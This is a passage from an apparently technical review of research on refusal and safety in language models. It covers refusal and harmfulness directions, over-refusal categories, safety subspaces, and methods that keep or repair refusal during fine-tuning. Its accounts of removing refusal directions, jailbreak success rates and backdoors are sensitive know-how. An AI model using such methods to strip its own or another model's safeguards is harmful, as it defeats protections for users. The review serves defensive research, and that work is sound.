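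This is stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. "No" is a negative reply, so a refusal direction that makes negative replies more likely would keep the answer at "No" even if it also carried some information about harm. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests did tend to produce "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly carries surface cues for refusing, which fits these results, but the test can't rule out that it also carries some information about harm.

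They also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations still grouped these requests with harmful ones almost as clearly as before. Zhao and colleagues report a similar result for the refusal representation. A model can therefore stop refusing while the internal signals associated with refusal look nearly intact. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) also found, across 18 languages, that models could represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

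### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests because they lack information or can't do what the user asks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concerned safety, content policy or professional advice. Two covered things the model can't do, including questions that treat it as a person, and two covered incomplete or unanswerable requests. The eleventh came from XSTest, a dataset for studying the refusal of harmless requests (over-refusal).

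Each category's direction was the mean activation on 32 prompts that called for refusal minus the mean on 32 harmless prompts. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crime were very close, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and for incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. Directions estimated from different prompts in the same category had similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

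A difference in means also reflects what the prompts are about, so different directions don't by themselves prove different kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered the same 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal. With strong steering along any of the directions, Gemma refused roughly 90% or more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The researchers describe this as a single control knob, because with every direction, more refusal came with more over-refusal.

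However, steering this strong leaves little room for the directions to differ. At 30% of that strength, Gemma refused 91–99% of the prompts that called for refusal, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. The four directions for incomplete, unanswerable or impossible requests and for questions that treat the model as a person produced rates of 38–40%, while the safety, policy, advice and over-refusal directions produced rates of 56–82%. All the directions led towards refusing nearly everything, but some reached that point at much lower strengths.

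The directions also changed how the models refused. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, one direction made Gemma reply that it is an AI and can't steal, and another made it reply that it didn't understand. Across 25 harmful prompts, steering along the direction for treating the model as a person led Gemma to cite its own limitations in every refusal. Llama and Qwen, when steered along the same direction, most often cited safety.

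Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. Of the 11 category directions in Gemma, ten stopped at most 4% of the model's refusals when removed, and the other stopped 14%. Removing a direction estimated from short, clearly refused questions across all the categories stopped 79% on average. Joad and colleagues take the success of directions estimated from a broad range of questions as evidence that all kinds of refusal share a component.

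The choice of prompts seems to matter as much as their variety. In Qwen, the same method stopped only 51% of refusals on average, while a direction based on 32 refused prompts from a single safety dataset stopped 87%. So a vector that causes refusal when added may have little effect when removed, and an editor who tests only addition or only removal could protect the wrong directions.

#### A shared core and specific features

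Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions act alike. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. For every category, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten features also raised refusal and over-refusal. Vectors rebuilt from the top-ranked features had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original category directions.

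On this account, each refusal direction combines core features shared by all the categories with features specific to a subject or style. GPT-4 labelled some of the shared features as harmful or prohibited content. The specific features included ones for requests to transcribe audio and demands for exact predictions of the future. Strengthening any of the directions strengthens the core features, so the model refuses more. The specific features influence the reasons it gives.

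The evidence for the core is suggestive. Of the 1,000 top-ranked features in each category, between 878 and 893 appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer of Gemma. But lists this long may include many features that hardly distinguish refused from answered prompts, and most of the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes their lists more alike. The labels also depend on context. GPT-4 described one feature as a sign of harmful public communications in the combined data, but as a sign of unsupported media requests in another dataset.

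Another result from Joad and colleagues complicates the separation by token position. In Gemma, they compared two directions that start from answered harmless prompts. One goes to refused harmless prompts, and the other, the usual one, goes to refused harmful prompts. Both contrast refusing with complying, yet their average cosine similarity was about 0.1. If activations near the end of the template reflected only refusal, the similarity should have been much higher. Harmfulness probably still affects those activations, although the estimates for wrongly refused prompts were less stable.

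*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise found that the over-refusal direction aligned only partly with the general refusal direction. Accounting for 80% of the variance in activations took substantially more dimensions for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests.

### The case against a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that protecting a subspace protects safety. Some proposed defences assume that the weight changes made during alignment training show where safety is located. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, by checking whether those changes affect harmful behaviour more than useful learning.

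For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's. They then used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ordered by size, to find the k main directions of the change. If these directions form the columns of U_k, the matrix P = U_k U_kᵀ projects onto their span. A later weight change ΔW then splits into two parts:

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW

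PΔW lies within the alignment subspace, and (I − P)ΔW lies outside it. Applying only (I − P)ΔW to an output matrix is the same as an output-side constraint with U_k in place of R.

They fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics examples to get a useful update, and on 4,000 harmful answers to get a harmful one. They then kept only the part of each update within the alignment subspace. As controls, they used k directions chosen at random from the full decomposition of the alignment change, and the main directions of a random matrix. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

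If the subspace were specific to safety, it should preserve more of the harmful update's effect than of the useful one's. The table, calculated from the reported scores, shows how much of each effect remained in two of the models when k was a quarter of its maximum.

| Model | Effect of full update | Remaining with alignment subspace | Remaining with random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Accuracy: 0.47 to 0.61 | 43% | 21% |
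| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Harmfulness: 1.55 to 2.09 | 46% | 19–20% |
| Llama 2 7B | Accuracy: 0.20 to 0.30 | 40% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmfulness: 1.74 to 3.41 | 36% | 10% |

In Qwen, the alignment subspace roughly doubled both effects compared with the controls. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that weight changes along its directions strongly affect behaviour of any kind. The Llama 2 figures fit this conclusion less well, because the subspace's advantage over the controls was much larger for harmfulness than for accuracy. This hints at something specific to safety, but the evidence is weak because the accuracy scores are rounded to the nearest hundredth.

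Their next experiment was closer to a real defence. They trained a model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update within the alignment subspace. This reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random directions did, and it reduced accuracy faster.

Perhaps safety occupies some other subspace, which the alignment changes don't reveal. To check this, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap there. They measured overlap as

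overlap = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

where the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main directions of the two updates, k_A and k_B are the numbers of these directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the most similar pair. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more.

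Ponkshe and colleagues found the same overall pattern with models they had trained specifically on safe answers, and with direct preference optimisation, a different alignment method. They also compared activations on mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those on the mathematics prompts. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and isn't linearly separable.

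### How far the results conflict

This conclusion has good support for subspaces of weight updates, but it does not extend to every direction in activation space. The classifiers that Wei and colleagues trained on activations could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions, and the refusal studies changed the models' behaviour by adding or removing single vectors.

A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when their activation subspaces overlap. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both groups vary mainly along the first coordinate and span the same plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them. The difference in means lies along the second coordinate because it compares the groups' centres, whereas the overlap measure compares the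 directions they span.

The overlap between two weight updates can also stay low when they share a few important directions. If each update has 500 main directions, one direction that both share exactly adds only 1/500, or 0.002, to the overlap. A shared five-dimensional refusal subspace would add 0.01. Two updates could therefore strongly affect the same refusal directions without being unusually similar overall.

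The disagreement is partly about what counts as a safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a subspace that affects safety and little else, where a defence could block harmful changes without limiting useful ones. The refusal studies looked for directions that influence whether a model refuses, which can also serve other purposes. Removing these directions lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA, which suggests that they often affect more than refusal.

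### Protecting a fixed subspace

If the basis vectors of a concept cone form the columns of R, the constraint RᵀW′ = RᵀW protects the whole cone, because every vector in it is a weighted sum of those columns. Protecting only one refusal direction would leave the others unprotected. But the constraint also protects mixtures such as b_1 − b_2 that may have no effect on refusal, which leaves fewer ways to edit the weights to remove a backdoor.

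Researchers haven't settled how many refusal directions to protect. Kim and colleagues protect a four-dimensional refusal subspace when removing a backdoor, a size within the range that Wollschläger and colleagues found in other models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) describes a method that finds a refusal subspace in seconds in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models. Removing this subspace suppressed refusal better than removing those found by other methods. How the subspaces relate to each other remains an open question, so two people editing the same model could protect different ones.

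Wollschläger and colleagues measured interactions between perpendicular directions, so removing a backdoor direction may weaken refusal even if that direction is perpendicular to the protected ones. Their independence condition would remove this risk only if an editor also tested it for the backdoor direction, on harmful prompts without the trigger.

The results of Zhao and colleagues affect which token positions an editor should use to estimate R. The positions matter only for finding the directions, because an output-side constraint applies at every token. If an editor uses only template tokens, R may omit the harmfulness direction almost entirely. With a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the two directions, protecting only the refusal direction covers about 1% of the harmfulness direction's squared length. An edit could then weaken the model's recognition of harm in the user's instruction,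 which would make later layers less likely to produce a refusal. Including both directions in R would guard against this, but the fine-tuning experiment shows why editors still need to test the model's answers.

The choice of prompts is just as important for the kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues studied. If R is estimated only from dangerous requests, it may leave out much of what makes a model say that it lacks information or can't perform a task. After the edit, the model might still refuse to help with a crime but make up the contents of an attachment it never received. A test set of only harmful requests would not reveal this change.

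Ponkshe and colleagues' results are evidence against taking R from the largest weight changes made during alignment. They are less direct evidence against choosing R for its effect on refusal, because Ponkshe and colleagues did not test such an R as a constraint on weight updates. Their contaminated training also rewarded harmful answers, so it could increase harmfulness through any direction left unconstrained. A single projection that removes a backdoor does not optimise for harmful answers, and the damage it does to refusal depends on how the backdoor direction interacts with the rest of the network. Removing a backdoor by further training is riskier for refusal than a single projection if the training data reward the model for answering every request.

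## 2025–2026: keeping refusal fixed during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning weakens refusal by disturbing a few directions, a developer can try to keep those directions fixed during fine-tuning. Several groups built methods on this idea in 2025 and 2026. Some methods penalise changes along refusal directions, while others rule out certain weight updates. Another approach strengthens refusal after fine-tuning has weakened it, but this risks making the model refuse harmless requests too.

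### How far the refusal direction drifts

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction during fine-tuning. They trained chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs (passes over the data) on 6,659 reasoning problems with worked solutions and 10,000 everyday examples from Alpaca. At several points, they re-estimated the direction at each layer as a difference in means and measured its cosine similarity with the original:

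cos θ = (r_0 · r_t) / (‖r_0‖ ‖r_t‖)

Here r_0 is the direction before training and r_t the direction at checkpoint t. The lower the value, the further the direction has rotated.

The refusal direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but still large near the output.

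Rotation alone doesn't prove that refusal has weakened. A difference in means can rotate because the model now represents the subjects of the prompts differently, while the old direction still works. The experiments in *RefusalGuard* therefore help, because they also measured how strongly harmful prompts activate the original refusal subspace. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 10 harmful examples reduced this activation and rotated the subspace. A third measure was the share of a training step's effect on an activation that falls inside the original subspace:

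‖B_0 B_0ᵀ Δh‖ / ‖Δh‖

The columns of B_0 are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, and Δh is the change the step makes to the activation. This share and the share of harmful answers rose together during training. These are correlations from training on harmful data, which may damage refusal differently from training on mathematics problems or medical questions.

### ProCon: a penalty on the projection

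Du and colleagues tested the causal claim by trying to prevent the drift. Their method, ProCon (short for projection constraint), first records how far each activation x extends along the original refusal direction, z_0 = rᵀx, at every layer and for every token of the training answers. During training it recomputes this projection as z_t and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_task + α · (average over examples of Σ |z_t − z_0|)

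The sum runs over layers and answer tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Activations can still move freely in directions perpendicular to r.

With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the models kept more of their refusal behaviour and learned the task about as well as before. Raising α to 1 or 2 preserved even more refusal behaviour, but the models learned the task less well. Du and colleagues made two changes to avoid this trade-off.

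The first is a warm-up that applies a strong penalty for the first few epochs, because the direction drifts most at the start, and then switches to ordinary fine-tuning with no penalty. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. Keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up brought no reliable improvement.

Du and colleagues suggest that the high loss at the start of training causes large updates, and that the warm-up helps the model get through them. They also found that models improve little at the task during the warm-up, so much of the learning must happen after the penalty is removed. Their explanation is incomplete because it is unclear why this later learning does less damage than it would have done at the start.

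The second change is to add 1,000 safety-related examples to the training data, which might help the penalty detect changes on harmful prompts. For example, suppose harmless prompts have an average component of 2 along r and harmful prompts an average of 7. If training lowered the harmful average to 4 but left the harmless average at 2, a penalty computed only on harmless examples would stay at zero.

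Du and colleagues tested the models on two sets of plain harmful requests and four sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). The table gives the share of prompts whose answers contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, averaged over the six sets. Like Wei and colleagues, they call this share an attack success rate.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Warm-up | Warm-up and safety examples |
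|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

In the last column, accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about one percentage point of accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4o's harm ratings followed the same pattern as the phrase-matching results. For Llama 2, the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.20 to 3.33 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 1.44 with the full method.

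The safety examples account for part of the improvement, since they also teach refusal directly. In Llama 2, adding them to ordinary fine-tuning without any penalty gave 35.3%, so the penalty contributed too. The evidence that the penalty helps is weaker for Llama 3. A rival method called SWAT, which shifts more of the learning onto parts of the model less important for safety, reached 11.0% with the same safety examples, close to ProCon's 9.2%.

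ProCon reduced both the drift and the number of harmful answers, which supports the view that drift is one cause of the damage. But a strong penalty at every layer also limits training in general, as the lower task accuracy at high α shows, and a model that changes less usually keeps more of its refusal behaviour. Penalising movement along a random direction by the same amount would help separate the two effects.

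The penalty worked better on all layers than on the last layer alone. Llama 2 failed to refuse 28.8% of harmful prompts when all layers were penalised, compared with 48.3% when only the last layer was. Earlier layers may build up the refusal signal, in which case penalising only the last layer would not preserve how the model computes it.

### GuardSpace: ruling out updates that affect harmful prompts

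ProCon discourages changes along one direction. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop fine-tuning from affecting the model's response to harmful prompts at all. Their method, GuardSpace, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune cheaply. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

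W* = W + BA

LoRA normally starts with B at zero. GuardSpace starts from parts of W that matter little for harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues feed the model 520 harmful prompts and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X. They then compute C = XXᵀ, which records how strongly these prompts use each input direction, and apply singular value decomposition to the product WC:

WC = UΣVᵀ

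Multiplying the result by the inverse of C recovers W as a sum of components, ordered by importance for harmful prompts. GuardSpace initializes A and B with the 128 least important components and freezes the rest.

This choice affects only where training starts, and A and B could still move in a harmful direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a null-space constraint. They decompose C into perpendicular directions, keep those that the harmful prompts do not use, and make these the columns of a matrix Q̂. The projector P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ then filters every input to the adapters:

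output = (W′ + BAP)x, with W′ = W − B_0A_0P

B_0 and A_0 are the starting values, so the model's initial outputs are unchanged. For any collected harmful input, Px = 0, so the adapters contribute nothing, regardless of how training changes their values.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were unsafe. They used a classifier to judge the models' answers to harmful prompts held out from training. They also removed each part of the method in turn for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K.

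| Method | Harmful-response rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting values only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both parts | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all the protection. Without it, the harmful-response rate was 52.0%. Starting in a direction unimportant for safety does little to keep training in that direction, and the starting values seem mainly to help the model learn mathematics.

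The unsafe examples also make the difference look larger than it would be for ordinary customers. With entirely harmless data, plain LoRA had a harmful-response rate of 8.8%, and GuardSpace lowered it to 2.8%. AsFT, an earlier method that penalises updates that depart from the weight change made during alignment, did slightly better at 2.4%. GuardSpace's advantage over AsFT appeared as the share of unsafe data grew. When 20% of the data was unsafe, the rate was 60.0% for LoRA, 20.8% for AsFT and 2.4% for GuardSpace.

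GuardSpace's accuracy is more surprising, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical prompts produce overlapping activations. Blocking the directions that harmful prompts use should therefore also make mathematics harder to learn. But GuardSpace was no less accurate than LoRA on Llama 2, and only one percentage point less accurate on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct (65.4% against 66.4%). The remaining directions were evidently enough for this task, which needed only a small training set. A task that requires more new knowledge could be harder to learn using only those directions.

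The protection also depends on having enough harmful prompts. A projector built from 120 prompts left a harmful-response rate of 24.8%, while using more than about 220 lowered it to between 4% and 6%. But too many prompts can leave no room for an update that keeps the outputs on them exactly the same. If each of 520 prompts had 20 tokens, they would supply 10,400 input vectors, more than the 4,096 input coordinates of most matrices in Llama 2 7B. These vectors could easily use every direction. The update would then have to be limited to directions they use very little, and the outputs on harmful prompts would be only approximately unchanged.

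### CWAC: weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that neither a constraint on weights nor one on activations is enough by itself. Their argument starts from a single layer with weight matrix W and input h, whose output is y = Wh. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, the output changes by

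Δy = (W + ΔW)(h + Δh) − Wh = ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh

When both changes are small, their product ΔW Δh is much smaller than the other terms. Dropping it gives the first-order change:

Δy ≈ ΔW h + W Δh

To include the layer's nonlinear function, Peng and colleagues also multiply each coordinate of this sum by the function's slope at that point.

A toy layer with a single weight shows how each term can cause damage. Let W = 2 and h = 3, so the output is 6. Reducing only the input to 2 lowers the output to 4, and reducing only the weight to 1.5 lowers it to 4.5. Making both changes lowers it to 3, but the first-order formula gives 2.5 because it leaves out the product of the two changes.

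Constraining only the weight change ΔW leaves the term W Δh unconstrained. If a method instead constrains only the input change Δh on a set of reference prompts, ΔW h remains unconstrained, and ΔW h′ could be large for a new prompt with a different input h′. Peng and colleagues conclude that both constraints are necessary.

That conclusion is too general. Exact null-space constraints on every matrix leave the model's computation on protected prompts unchanged, so Δh is zero at every layer (see the background section). The argument for two constraints applies when some matrices are unconstrained or when a prompt lies outside the protected set. Both conditions occur in practice, and the method that Peng and colleagues propose leaves some matrices unconstrained.

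Peng and colleagues' method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), has two parts. The weight constraint resembles GuardSpace's projector but applies only to the matrix that writes each MLP block's output to the residual stream. They collect this matrix's inputs on harmful prompts that the original model refuses, then project the matrix's gradients onto the input directions that these prompts use least, up to a small threshold. Attention blocks and the earlier matrices of each MLP block can still change, which is how Δh can arise.

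For the activation constraint, they train a sparse autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refuses. From its features they choose the 100 most relevant to safety, and record how active these features are on harmful prompts before fine-tuning. A penalty then keeps the features near their original levels:

L = L_task + λ · (average of ‖f_now − f_before‖²)

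where f is the vector of feature activations on a harmful prompt, and λ is 0.5. Harmful prompts are therefore part of each training step, but the model never trains on answers to them.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of four chat models on 5,000 harmless examples from one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, and solving GSM8K maths problems. In their main results for Llama-2-7B, the average harmful-response rate was 52.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.9% with AsFT and 10.8% with CWAC. Average task accuracy was about 85% with both ordinary fine-tuning and CWAC. Zhang and colleagues measured a much lower harmful-response rate, 8.8%, for LoRA on harmless GSM8K data, but the two papers' results aren't directly comparable because Peng and colleagues used five times as many examples and updated the whole model.

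A separate experiment tested whether both constraints are needed. The table shows harmful-response rates, averaged from the reported scores for the three tasks.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

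Either constraint alone prevented most of the increase seen with ordinary fine-tuning. Combining them helped clearly in Llama-3 and Gemma but only slightly in Llama-2, and in Mistral the weight constraint worked better alone. However, the combination gave higher task accuracy in all four models, including Mistral (86.2% compared with 82.2%). These results support using both constraints by default, but they don't support the claim that a single constraint must fail.

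CWAC also became less effective with harsher training. When half of the training examples for the sentiment task were harmful, Llama-2-7B's harmful-response rate was 30.8% with CWAC, compared with 82.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. In another test, the harmful-response rate with CWAC rose from 35% to 68% as Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate. Larger steps change the unconstrained matrices more, and a penalty can discourage the resulting shift in activations but not prevent it. Peng and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on explicit harmful requests, and left subtler requests and stronger jailbreaks to future work.

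### SAGE: learning only outside the refusal subspace

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change weights. It can leave the model frozen and learn small edits to its activations, which it applies whenever the model runs. Safety-Aware Gated Editing (SAGE), a 2026 method described in *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation*, restricts such edits to directions perpendicular to refusal. It first estimates a refusal subspace. It then learns edits that add to activations or rescale them, with gates that keep most of the edits switched off. With the subspace's basis vectors as the columns of R, as before, one can write the constraint as

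h′ = h + (I − RRᵀ) δ(h)

where δ(h) is the edit that the model would otherwise make. Like an output-side constraint on weights, this keeps the refusal components the same at the point of the edit for every input.

The researchers adapted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ARC and BoolQ, two question-answering tests, using little data. SAGE stayed competitive on accuracy and consistently produced fewer harmful answers on three public test sets than standard low-cost fine-tuning or activation edits without the constraint. A second account, *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing*, reports that accuracy also remained competitive on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The comparison with unconstrained edits is more informative than the one with fine-tuning because the two kinds of edit differ only in whether they can change the refusal subspace.

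*RefusalGuard* describes a softer version of this constraint. It too learns activation edits on a frozen model, but adds a penalty equal to the squared length of the part of each edit inside the refusal subspace:

L_geom = average of ‖RRᵀ(h′ − h)‖²

A penalty lets the model use a refusal direction when the gain on the task is large enough. The penalty's average also covers only the task's training examples, so an edit could have no refusal component on those examples and a large one on a harmful prompt. SAGE avoids this second problem. Even so, *RefusalGuard* reports harmful-answer rates comparable to those of the original models across the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

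Like output-side constraints, both versions may omit directions that matter, and they don't prevent drift in later layers. Constraining the model's token predictions instead avoids the need to choose directions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes PACT, which keeps the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related tokens close to that of the original model at each step of an answer. The rest of the vocabulary is largely free to change. PACT directly constrains the words of a refusal, but not how the model arrives at them.

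### Repairing refusal afterwards

A developer may receive a model after the damage has happened, when it's too late to constrain the training. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) propose Rank-One Safety Injection, which strengthens refusal with a single edit to the weights. They estimate a refusal direction s from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then change every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

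W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. For an input z, the edited layer writes an extra α(w̄ᵀz) along s. The edit needs no training and adds no cost when the model runs.

The factor w̄ᵀz equals the average coordinate of the layer's original output. The formula does not tie this number to whether a request is harmful, and when the number is negative, the edit pushes away from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues intend the edit as a small, consistent push towards refusal on typical inputs. Such a push should also affect harmless requests, so any harm it does has to be measured by experiment.

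They measured refusals on 550 harmful instructions and compliance on 512 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. These are the results for five of the nine chat models they tested:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% to 99.3% | 98.6% to 91.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% to 92.7% | 99.2% to 95.9% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% to 99.5% | 99.6% to 97.7% |
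| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% to 100% | 100% to 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% to 99.1% | 99.6% to 99.6% |

The edit reduced compliance with harmless instructions slightly in the larger models but substantially in the smallest. Qwen2.5-0.5B failed to comply with about 44 of the 512 harmless instructions after the edit, compared with 7 before. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that even in the small models, refusals of harmful requests rose more than compliance with harmless ones fell. That comparison gives both kinds of request equal weight, although most users rarely ask for anything harmful. If Qwen2.5-0.5B received 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, the edit would prevent about 9 harmful answers and about 720 helpful ones.

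Testing on ordinary Alpaca instructions probably also underestimates how often the edited model refuses harmless requests. The model is most likely to refuse those that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and a random sample of everyday instructions contains few of these. But the edit did protect against jailbreaks. In one set, the share that got harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%.

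Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied the edit to Dolphin models, which their developers had deliberately trained not to refuse. These models refuse so rarely that a difference in means may not capture a refusal direction. The researchers therefore estimated the direction with a system prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests, then removed the prompt for the tests. In the Dolphin version of Qwen2.5-3B, the edit raised refusals of harmful requests from 50.0% to 86.0%, but it lowered them to 33.6% when the direction was estimated without the system prompt. A repair can therefore weaken refusal further if the damaged model no longer provides a good estimate of the refusal direction.

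When the original chat model is available, it can supply the direction instead. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction r from the model before fine-tuning and edit the fine-tuned model's weights as follows:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ U Uᵀ W

The columns of U are the main directions of the layer's output on harmful prompts. The edit amplifies what the layer already writes along r within these directions. If α is 0.2 and everything the layer writes along r lies within these directions, a harmful request for which it writes 5 gets an extra 1, while a harmless request for which it writes 0.5 gets an extra 0.1. The method, called SPECTRA, should therefore affect harmless requests less than adding the same amount along r for every request would, and Chhabra and colleagues report a negligible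 change in false refusals. But it can't restore refusal in a layer that has stopped writing along r, because there is nothing left to amplify.

To choose the direction, they tried a simpler edit without U on a version of Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tuned for medicine. Attacks using optimised meaningless suffixes succeeded in 31% of cases before the edit, 25% after an edit with the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction, and 4% after an edit with the original model's direction. The original direction therefore still controlled refusal in the fine-tuned model, even though fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which the estimation procedure finds a direction. However, this model had not lost all its refusal behaviour, since it already refused every plain harmful request in the test before the edit.

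Repairs can also target components of the model. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes an edit that permanently scales up the attention heads involved in detecting harm and in refusing. In some models, it also scales up individual neurons. The edited models were substantially safer than the originals, even when the researchers optimised new suffixes against the edited weights.

All these repairs are meant for models that refuse too little. In a model with a targeted refusal backdoor, strengthening the refusal direction could make the attack more effective. An owner who plans to repair refusal after removing a backdoor would therefore need to test harmless prompts with and without the trigger.

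## 2024–2026: factual edits and steering vectors also weaken refusal

Fine-tuning changes a model through many small training steps. Removing a backdoor direction is a more limited edit, a single calculation applied to a set of matrices. Two other techniques resemble this edit more closely than fine-tuning does: knowledge editing, which rewrites individual facts in the weights, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Both can weaken refusal even when used for a harmless purpose.

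### How an edit inserts a fact

Locate-then-edit methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the latest Olympic Games", "took place in" and "Paris". They first locate the layers that matter most for recalling such facts, usually a few MLP blocks in the early or middle part of the model. They then treat each block's output matrix W as a store of keys and values. The key k (z in the background section) is the input to W when the model processes the subject and relation. The value Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream, encodes the object.

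To replace "Paris" with another city, the editor first searches for a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer. The weight change then follows from a formula. In ROME, a method from 2022, it is

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

where k₁ is the key of the fact to be changed. Multiplying W + Δ by k₁ gives exactly v₁, so the edited layer writes the new value. But the output for any other key k also changes, by the correction v₁ − Wk₁ times k₁ᵀk / k₁ᵀk₁. If k₁ = (1, 2) and an unrelated fact has the key (2, 0), that fraction is 2/5, and the unrelated fact's value shifts by 40% of the correction.

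MEMIT, a successor from 2023, inserts many facts at once and penalises changes to the values of existing facts. Its edits are therefore a compromise between inserting the new facts and preserving the old ones.

### AlphaEdit's null space, and why it leaks

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace this compromise with a null-space constraint. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and compute a projector P onto the input directions that these keys don't use. The update is then ΔP, with Δ chosen to minimise

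‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The three terms insert the new facts, keep the update small and protect the earlier edits. This problem also has a closed-form solution. If PK₀ = 0, the layer's output for the Wikipedia facts cannot change, no matter how many edits follow.

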